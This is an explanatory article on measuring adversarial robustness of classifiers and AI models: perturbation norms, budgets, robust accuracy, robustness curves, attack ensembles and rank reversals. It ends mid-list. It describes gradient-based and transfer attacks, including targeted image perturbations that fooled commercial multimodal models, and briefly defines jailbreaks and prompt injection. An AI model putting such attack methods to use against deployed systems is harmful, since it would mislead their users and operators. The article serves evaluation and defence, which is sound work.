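# Measuring robust accuracy across attack budgets and input slices

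## Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a machine learning model still handles correctly while an attacker alters them within a stated limit. Researchers developed the measure for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the same kind of question now arises for language models and for AI agents, which act through software tools. The figure means little without the limit, because an attacker who may change more, try more often or use more computing power will do at least as much damage. The same model can therefore score well at a tight limit and badly at a loose one. An average over all test inputs can also be high while the model fails on a group of inputs where failure does the most harm.

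### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model err. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint layer of noise, the classifier labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the pictures and notes that a human sees no change.

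For each colour value in the picture, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's loss, the error score that training pushes down. They then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. The added noise is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss, ∇ₓJ is its gradient (how J responds to a small change in each colour value) and ε is the size of the shift. Their ε of 0.007 corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Such small shifts can matter because there are so many of them. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifts of ε that all push the output the same way change it by εmn, and n is very large for a photograph. Random noise of the same strength would have done almost nothing, because random shifts mostly cancel out.

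Attacks of this family still work on far larger models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered photographs so that commercial AI models would describe a different picture chosen by the attackers. They changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255. Across 100 pairs of pictures, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-5, 85% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and 70% against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

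### Threat models and norms

Those percentages depend on what the attacker wanted, knew and could change. Together these make up the *threat model*, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The panda attack was untargeted, since any wrong label would do, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's was targeted. Goodfellow and colleagues had white-box access, so they could read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. The commercial models were black boxes that returned only text, so the attackers computed their changes on open models and relied on those changes also working on the commercial ones. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because a defender cannot count on keeping the design secret. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns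 that success rates from different threat models or for different goals cannot be ranked directly, because they measure different risks.

The capabilities part of a threat model contains the *attack budget*, the limit on the attacker's effort. For images this is usually the size of the change, and measuring size requires a norm, a rule that turns a long list of changes into one number. Four are in common use:

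- The ℓ0 norm counts how many entries changed (in practice, often how many pixels).
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in the chosen norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value at once, each by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the full range.

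Budgets in different norms are hard to compare. Each image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 uses exactly an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but the change has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) sets as the standard ℓ2 budget for that dataset. Turning one black pixel white uses only one pixel of an ℓ0 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget about thirty times over. Budgets in current papers therefore look very different. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses budgets of 5 to 100 changed pixels, while *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests robust models at ℓ1 budgets from 2 on CIFAR-10 up to 255 on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs.

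Norms only roughly represent what real attackers can do, such as rotating a picture or putting a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede this but argue that a model that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, though passing the norm test does not guarantee robustness to realistic changes. Croce and colleagues add that the customary thresholds are small enough to leave the true label unchanged, so a changed answer is an error.

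### Three percentages and their denominators

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered test images correctly. Its *clean accuracy* is 90%. If an attacker working within the budget can make it misclassify 300 of those 900, its *robust accuracy* is 60%, because it still labels 600 of the 1,000 images correctly under attack.

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of inputs on which the classifier predicts the correct class for all possible perturbations in the allowed set. With Δ for that set, f for the classifier and yᵢ for the true label of input xᵢ, this is

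robust accuracy = (number of i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ) / n.

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation, so a single successful perturbation makes it count as an error, even if all the others fail. The attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

*Attack success rate* has a different denominator from robust accuracy. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) calculate attack success rate over the inputs that the model originally classified correctly, and robust accuracy over the full test set. In the example, the attack success rate is 300 out of 900, or 33%, whereas subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives 40%. When both figures describe the same untargeted attack, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy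 × (1 − attack success rate). Carlini and colleagues note that some papers instead count any changed prediction as a success, even if the original prediction was wrong.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports results for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attack success rate of just under 20%. Across all 98 models, clean accuracy averaged 87.49% and robust accuracy averaged 53.44%. The best undefended classifier reached 99.5% on clean images, 5.9 points higher than the most robust defended model. Whether that loss of clean accuracy is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm an error would do, so robust accuracy should always be reported with clean accuracy.

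### Why a failed attack proves little

Evaluators cannot check every allowed perturbation. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so the number of combinations can be thousands of digits long. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Evaluators therefore run attacks, which search for a harmful perturbation, usually by following the gradient.

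A successful search shows that the model is not robust on that image. When a search fails, either no harmful perturbation exists or the search missed it. Evaluators count the image as robust in both cases, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can lower it but not raise it.

The gap between the two can be large. Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) succeeded against it 100% of the time. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, reports that more than half of the defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, had claimed significantly more robustness than their defences provided. Carlini compares these defences to changing a cipher that shifts each letter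 by 13 places so that it shifts by 14. The change defeats anyone who keeps shifting back by 13, but the cipher is no safer than before.

Attacks commonly fail because of gradient masking, in which the gradient is zero or misleading and the search misses adversarial examples that exist. Gradient masking can arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers trained on voting data, traces the zero gradients in some of them to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. One check is to use a search that doesn't rely on gradients. Croce and colleagues routinely test models with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, and one model had a robust accuracy of 18.50% against it. When they ran the suite's gradient-free attack on the same model with 30 restarts instead of one, at the same perturbation budget, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

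Even strong attacks miss different inputs. On CIFAR-10 models, the new attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* broke 455 images that an established ensemble missed, and missed 263 that the ensemble broke. Using either one alone therefore overstates robustness. The sound procedure is to run several different kinds of attack and count an image as robust only if none of them breaks it.

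A *certificate* is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs with both a correct answer and such a proof, so it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a simple way to obtain a certificate, interval bound propagation. The verifier starts from the range of values each input could take, computes the range of possible outputs from the first layer of the network, and repeats this layer by layer up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the input is certified. The computed ranges are wider than the real ones, though, so the proof often fails for inputs that no attack could break. Exact verification avoids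 this overestimate but is NP-hard, and its running time can grow exponentially with problem size.

In the example of 1,000 images, suppose that a verifier certifies 450 of the 600 that survived the attack. True robust accuracy on this test set is then between 45% and 60%, because the other 150 images have been neither broken nor proved safe. Croce and colleagues find that the lower bound is often far below the true value, especially for models that weren't trained for certification, and their benchmark reports only the upper bound. The advantage of a certificate is that it can be refuted outright. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample inside the guaranteed region is enough, whereas a robust accuracy of 60% already allows for some successful attacks. The guarantee covers only the inputs that the verifier examined and the perturbations it allowed for, and some methods give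 it only with high probability. Many methods also report the certified radius, which is how far the guarantee extends around each input.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the number of attempts

Tests of language models mostly use two kinds of attack. A *jailbreak* is an input, usually written by the user, that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's.

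Pixel budgets do not carry over well to text edits or jailbreaks. A norm suits images because a small change in colour values leaves the picture's content intact. But changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and someone writing a jailbreak has no original text to stay close to. Effort limits this attacker instead. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) lists three constraints on the attacker: number of queries, computing resources and time. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also includes computational effort as one of three parts of an attack's capability, alongside knowledge of the model and constraints such as perturbation budgets.

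Attempts are the easiest of these to count. They also matter because language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a prompt that fails nine times may work on the tenth. Evaluators therefore report the *attack success rate at k attempts*, the share of attack goals achieved at least once in k tries. Measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound, because a model that withstood 100 attempts may fail on the next one, or on a more skilful attacker's first.

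Some attacks use both kinds of budget. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy limited the change to each colour value and sent 121 queries per image to the model under attack. When they sent it no queries while preparing the images, success fell from 97% to 93% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A report that gave only the pixel budget would have left out the queries used to reach the higher success rates.

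### Slices and floors

Each of these measures produces an *aggregate score*, a single figure averaged over all test inputs. A *slice* is a subset of the inputs with a shared property, such as an image class, a patient group or a setting of use. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose operator may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but hardly at all about harmless programs flagged as malicious. Malicious programs are then a *critical slice*, one where failure is serious enough to need a separate requirement. That requirement is a *floor*, the minimum robust accuracy the slice must reach at a stated attack budget, whatever the aggregate score.

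Common practice leaves out much of what an operator would need to set an attack budget. Benchmarks fix the budget so that models are comparable. Croce and colleagues, for example, use ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) instead tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, which gives four points of a *robustness curve*, robust accuracy plotted against the attack budget. It remains unknown how a model behaves at unreported budgets and whether another model would do better there.

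Jung and Szyller observe that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. To find such inputs, they planted deliberately mislabelled images in a classifier's training data, choosing images likely to lie close to the boundary between two classes. They then searched for small changes that would restore the right label. In one defended model, the search succeeded on 91.10% of the planted images that the model had learned to mislabel, compared with an attack success rate of 36.82% on ordinary images at the same budget of 8/255. The comparison is uneven because a mislabelled image near a boundary should be easy to flip. But even without planted images, an operator with a critical slice needs to know which inputs make up the failures inside the average and whether they are the ones that matter most.

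## How a robustness curve is computed

Some inputs fail under a tiny change and others only under a large one. The *minimal adversarial distance* of an input, d(x), is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, measured in a chosen norm. It is zero if the model already gets the unaltered input wrong. The robustness curve follows directly from these distances:

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / n.

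This equals robust accuracy at budget ε, because a model gets an input right under every change of size up to ε exactly when the smallest harmful change is larger than ε.

For example, ten images might have ℓ∞ distances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 15, in units of 1/255.

| Budget ε (in 1/255) | Distances above the budget | ρ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 | 0.6 |
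| 8 | 9, 12, 15 | 0.3 |
| 15 | none | 0 |

The curve starts at the clean accuracy, ρ(0) = 0.9, because one image has a distance of zero. It then falls by 0.1 at each distance and is flat in between. The image at distance 8 counts as broken at a budget of 8, since the attacker may use the whole budget. Testing only at 8/255 would give a robust accuracy of 30%. It would give the same figure for a model on which all six of the newly broken images had a distance of exactly 8, although that model would score 90% at a budget of 7.

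### Origins

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea of the robustness curve to the "security evaluation curves" of Biggio and colleagues, citing *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers Under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018). Biggio and Roli also co-wrote *AttackBench*. Carlini and colleagues (2019) included the curve in their checklist for evaluating defences, mainly because its shape can expose a faulty attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used it as one of two main measures in testing 15 attacks against 16 models. Leaderboards nevertheless kept to a single attack budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) objects to this and proposes a way to measure whole curves with a controlled amount of computation.

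### Repeating a fixed-budget attack

A fixed-budget attack searches among all changes up to a given size and either finds one that causes an error or stops without finding one. Running it once per image yields one point on the curve. The simplest way to get more points is to repeat the attack over a grid of budgets. In the ten-image example, a grid of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 gives robust accuracies of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Each extra point requires another full attack, and the shape of the curve between the points is still unknown.

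Searching separately for each image gives a finer result. Dong and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. Cinà and colleagues start at a preset budget, which is 1/255 for the ℓ∞ norm. They double it after a failure or halve it after a success until they have one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then repeatedly test the midpoint. For the image at distance 5, the attack fails at 1, 2 and 4, then succeeds at 8, 6 and 5, so six runs show that it needs a budget between 4 and 5. Cinà and colleagues allow ten runs per image and shorten each one to keep the total within 2,000 queries. Each forward pass, which computes the model's output, counts as one query, as does each backward pass, which computes a gradient.

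The attack's mistakes carry over to the search. If the attack had failed at 6 by chance, the search would have moved up to the range between 6 and 8 and never tested 5.

### Minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack searches directly for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image, and returns the size of that change as a distance. Running it once per image gives a list of distances. The evaluator sorts the list and counts how many distances exceed any budget of interest, including budgets chosen after the attack ran. The evaluator can use the same list to compute a separate curve for any slice of the inputs without running more attacks.

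Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, designed such an attack, known as FMN, for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It tracks the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin turns negative when the model errs. FMN also keeps a radius, the current limit on the size of the change. Each round has two steps:

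1. FMN adjusts the radius. Before its first success, it estimates how far away the nearest error lies by dividing the margin by the rate at which the margin falls. If the margin is 0.6 and falls by 0.1 per unit of change, the estimate is 6 more units. After a success, FMN shrinks the radius by a small fraction to see whether a smaller change would do. If the model then gets the image right again, FMN expands the radius by a small fraction.
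2. FMN changes the image. It moves the colour values in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, then pulls the result back inside the radius and the valid colour range.

With a fraction of 0.05, a success at radius 6 shrinks the radius to 5.7, and a failure there expands it again to just under 6. Pintor and colleagues start the fraction at 0.05 or 0.3 and reduce it to 0.0001 over the run, so the swings become smaller and the image settles near the boundary between a right and a wrong answer. FMN returns the smallest change it found that caused a wrong answer. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later paper on tuning the attack, describes a version that starts with an unlimited radius so that the first steps can explore freely.

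FMN usually gets close to its final result quickly. On three defended CIFAR-10 models, Pintor and colleagues found that untargeted runs came within 10% of their 1,000-query result after 7 to 85 queries, depending on the model and the norm. On one digit classifier, FMN needed 631 queries under the ℓ1 norm. Although FMN computes the whole curve, it also beat projected gradient descent, the standard fixed-budget attack, in a comparison at a single budget. On the ImageNet classifier ResNet18, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004, FMN broke 55.2% of images and projected gradient descent broke 51.0%.

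In the AttackBench tests, the best type of attack depended on the norm. Minimum-norm attacks ranked first under ℓ0 and ℓ2, and a fixed-budget attack combined with a search over budgets ranked first under ℓ∞.

### Combining attacks image by image

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound at every budget, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. A curve drawn from certified radii lies on or below the true curve.

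Adding attacks can lower the measured curve but never raise it, because the evaluator keeps the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Suppose attack A finds a distance of 9 instead of 6 for the sixth image, attack B finds 10 instead of 8 for the seventh, and each is right about every other image. Either attack alone gives ρ(8) = 0.4, because it counts one broken image as robust. Taking the smaller distance for each image corrects both errors and gives 0.3. Using only the attack with the lower average distance would still give 0.4. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each input before averaging.

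AutoAttack applies this rule at a single budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from four attacks that tend to fail on different models:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss follows the gradient of the usual training loss and halves its step size when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that stays the same if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant.
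- FAB is a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Square Attack is a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

The choice of loss can greatly change the measured robust accuracy. On an extremely confident model, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, a case of gradient masking. One defended CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 79.67% against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but only 41.16% with the other loss. On another model, the four attacks separately left robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%. Together they left 29.35%, because they broke different images. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

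### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

Even a combined curve doesn't show how far it lies above the true one. Cinà and colleagues instead measure how far a single attack falls short of the best results from a large pool. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and kept the smallest distance that any implementation found for each image. The curve drawn from these distances is the *attack frontier*.

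The *Attack Optimality Index* (AOI) compares an attack's curve with the frontier, using the area under each:

AOI = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the frontier).

Here ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas are measured from 0 to ε₀. The product ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1.

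If the true distances form the frontier in the ten-image example, ε₀ is 15, the product is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, and the area under the frontier is 6.1. Attack A overestimated one distance by 3, which raises the area under its curve to 6.4. Its AOI is (13.5 − 6.4) / (13.5 − 6.1), or about 0.96. Attack B overestimated one distance by 2, so its AOI is about 0.97.

No attack in AttackBench averaged a perfect score under any norm, which supports combining them. Scores also differed widely between versions of the same attack. Auto-PGD under the ℓ1 norm scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26% in the popular software library ART. By default, ART restarted the attack five times instead of once, so the attack used up its queries before trying smaller budgets. An evaluator who relied on that version would have drawn a curve far too high. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, in *Evaluating the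 Evaluators*, urge practitioners to audit an attack's code before using it to judge a model.

A high AOI is less informative when the pool of attacks is weak, because the best attack can still score 1 if every attack in the pool misses the same harmful changes.

### Query tiers and the comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues use the index to build combinations of attacks for a fixed number of queries. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly give more queries to whichever attack would raise the average AOI most per query added, until the queries run out. They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model.

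The resulting combinations come in tiers of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each tier contains the one below it, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and resume the same run later. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the 4,000-query tier uses 800 queries for FMN and 3,200 for a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD that Scionis and colleagues developed.

They compared the tiers with AutoAttack over the whole curve, using the AOI, and at the standard budget for each norm. The table gives the results for the 13 test models. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

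| Norm | Average AOI, 4,000 → 12,000 queries | Models where the 12,000-query tier matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Models where it did so at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% → 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 98.83% → 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
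| ℓ∞ | 99.29% → 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The whole-curve comparison is somewhat uneven. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the real curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Under ℓ∞, the average scores differ by only about a third of a percentage point, too little to settle which is better. The ℓ2 result is more convincing because the new combinations also beat AutoAttack at the standard budget, which needed no interpolation.

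At the standard ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the test models, with the most robust models requiring the most. For a single figure at that budget, it uses fewer queries than the 12,000-query tier and is a slightly stronger attack. For a curve, AutoAttack needs a new run at every budget, while the tiers need only one run.

### Rejecting a candidate early

Extra queries can only lower a measured curve, so a test with fewer queries is sometimes enough to rule out a model. Suppose an evaluator has measured an established model with 12,000 queries per image and wants to know whether a new candidate beats it. The evaluator first attacks the candidate with 4,000 queries per image, on the same images and in the same norm. If the candidate's curve is already below the established model's at every budget, the remaining 8,000 queries cannot raise it.

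In an example from Scionis and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests, one model had a robust accuracy of 36.0% after 4,000 queries at a budget of 8/255, while another still had 66.7% after 12,000. The first model's curve was also lower at every other budget, so the evaluator could have rejected it after a third of the full number of queries.

The rule works in only one direction. If a candidate looks better after 4,000 queries, the evaluator has to continue, because it may look worse after 12,000. The rule also determines only how the two models would compare under the 12,000-query test. The established model's curve is itself an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and a new kind of attack might lower it below the candidate's.

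### Checks on the shape of the curve

A robustness curve must never rise as the budget grows. A change of size 4 is also within a budget of 8, so an image that fails at 4 must fail at 8. Counting from a list of distances guarantees this, but running the attack separately at each budget does not, because an attack can succeed at 4 and miss at 8. Carlini and colleagues treat such a rise as a sign of a flawed attack. The evaluator can remove the rise by carrying each success forward to all larger budgets, but an attack that missed those images at the larger budget has probably missed others too.

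The curve should also reach zero, because an attacker with no limit on the change could replace the image with one from another class. The plot should extend far enough to show this. Carlini and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of half the colour range is already enough to turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than random guessing at that budget. If the curve is still well above chance there, the attack is not working properly.

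A long plateau above zero usually has the same cause. In AttackBench, one library's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images under the ℓ∞ norm, even with no limit on the size of the change. A curve drawn from these results would level off at about 57%, suggesting robustness that no model could have. Short flat stretches are harmless. For example, the ten-image curve is flat between 9 and 12 because no image has a distance in between.

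A further check is to plot accuracy against the number of attack steps. In this plot, a plateau is a good sign. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original run was too short. Dong and colleagues also use this curve to measure the defence, and consider a model that falls to zero after 100 steps more resistant than one that falls after 10. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, which is a reason to discount that difference.

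Comparing attacks that use gradients with attacks that do not can reveal gradient masking. Gradient-based attacks have more information about the model, so they should find smaller changes that fool it. But in the AutoAttack tests, one defended CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 32.34% against the best gradient-based attack and only 20.44% against Square Attack, which does not use gradients. The gradients were evidently misleading the search, and a curve computed from gradient-based attacks alone would have been at least 11.9 points too high at that budget.

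### Where the method falls short

That gap matters for the attack frontier because the pools in AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* contain only gradient-based attacks. AttackBench's test models include the same type of defence. An attack can score close to 1 on such a model while the whole frontier lies well above the true curve. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients. They note that evaluators could add gradient-free attacks to the pool, since the method needs only a distance for each image. They add that evaluators would first have to decide how to count the queries of different kinds of attack. Until that is settled, an evaluator should run at least one gradient-free attack alongside the tiers.

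Minimum-norm attacks can overestimate the robustness of models with random components, because they stop at or just past the decision boundary, where a small random shift in the model can restore the right answer. Croce and Hein tested one randomised CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 63.07% with FAB, a minimum-norm attack, but 11.69% with Auto-PGD, which pushes further past the boundary. For such models, it is safer to draw the curve with repeated fixed-budget attacks that average over the randomness.

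Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, even if the attack finds every distance exactly.

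## Why the ranking of models depends on the budget

The ranking of two models can reverse when the attack budget changes, because robust accuracy at one budget measures only what fraction of points have a minimal adversarial distance above that budget, not how far above or below it those distances are. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers that both label every unaltered point correctly. One has a smooth boundary, with half the points within ε of it and the other half more than 2ε away. The other has a winding boundary, and every point is between ε and 2ε from it.

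At a budget of ε, the winding classifier has a robust error (1 minus robust accuracy) of 0, and the smooth one has 0.5. At 2ε, the winding classifier's robust error rises to 1, while the smooth one's stays at 0.5. Whoever chooses the budget could therefore make either one look far better than the other.

### Reversals at any chosen budgets

Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two finite sets of positive budgets with no value in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every budget in the first set and the other has the lower robust error at every budget in the second.

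The proof puts the data on a line and sets the two classifiers' thresholds so far apart that an attacker can push each point across only one of them. The two error curves therefore depend on different points, so each can take any shape. Suppose we want classifier A to have the lower error at budgets 1 and 3, and classifier B at budgets 2 and 4. A assigns class 1 to every number at or above −4, and B to every number at or above 4. All class-0 points lie below −4 and all class-1 points lie above 4, so both classifiers are correct on all unaltered data. A class-0 point just below −4 is close to A's threshold but more than 8 away from B's. The reverse is true of a class-1 point just above 4.

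Now put two class-0 points at −5.5 and two at −7.5, one class-1 point at 4.5 and two at 6.5.

| Budget | Points A gets wrong, of 7 | Points B gets wrong, of 7 | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | B |

Adding points further out extends the pattern to as many budgets as needed. The theorem shows only that such data can exist, so how often real models change rank has to be measured.

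### Evidence from trained models

Risse and colleagues measured the robust error of five small CIFAR-10 networks that earlier researchers had published. All the budgets use the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW, which trains on a provable bound on the loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
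| MMR + AT, adversarial training that also rewards wide margins | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV, which rewards wide margins in several norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training was the best of the four defences at 1/255, 5 points ahead of KW. It was 11 points behind KW at 4/255 and 19 points behind at 8/255, where it came last. Its last place is doubtful, since MMR-UNIV beat it by only one point there, but the reversal with KW is large. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks had just two convolutional layers and a single attack produced all the ℓ∞ figures.

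The budgets were typical for the time, and most researchers reported only one. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer had already proposed replacing single-budget results with curves in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019). Risse and colleagues then reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for one budget and five for a few. The other five covered budgets extensively, but three of those studied randomised smoothing, a certification method that produces a radius for each input anyway.

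The ranking of more recent models also changes with the budget. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 30 defended models at ten budgets. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places across the range. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved at least two.

But changes in rank can exaggerate small differences. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, three of the ten models had robust accuracies between 53.0% and 53.9%, too close to separate with 1,000 test images. Scionis and colleagues plot two crossings that are stronger evidence that rank depends on the budget. On CIFAR-10, one model led another by 70.3% to 58.9% at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but fell behind at larger budgets. On ImageNet, one model led another by 54.1% to 45.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 but also fell behind at larger budgets. Sampling error is unlikely to explain leads of 11 and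 9 points.

Crossings below the standard budget are easy to find, because every curve starts at the model's clean accuracy. On Croce and colleagues' RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the sixth-placed model has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and the first-placed model 93.68%. At 8/255 the first-placed model leads by 73.71% to 69.71%, so their curves must cross at a budget between 0 and 8/255. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) suggest interpreting the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as a difference in the budgets at which models are most robust.

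### Reversals between norms

Changing the norm can reorder models even more than changing the size of the budget. The table shows the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 models at the standard budget for each norm, using the model labels from Scionis and colleagues.

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
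| C8 | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |

C6 beats C8 by 31 points under ℓ∞, is about level with it under ℓ2 and loses to it by 44 points under ℓ1. C10 and C11 are more comparable because they come from the same paper and have the same architecture. C11 is 39 points ahead of C10 under ℓ1 and 13 points behind under ℓ∞. C9 was trained against all three norms but is not the best under any of them. Two models trained against ℓ0 attacks do well under ℓ0 but have robust accuracies of at most 7.4% at the standard budgets for the other norms.

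Three of the ten ImageNet models still ranked in the top four under every norm when Scionis and colleagues compared whole curves.

Göpfert and colleagues explain part of this with linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum w·x + b and choose the class by its sign. The distance from a point to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by a constant that depends on the norm:

- for ℓ1, the largest absolute weight;
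- for ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared weights;
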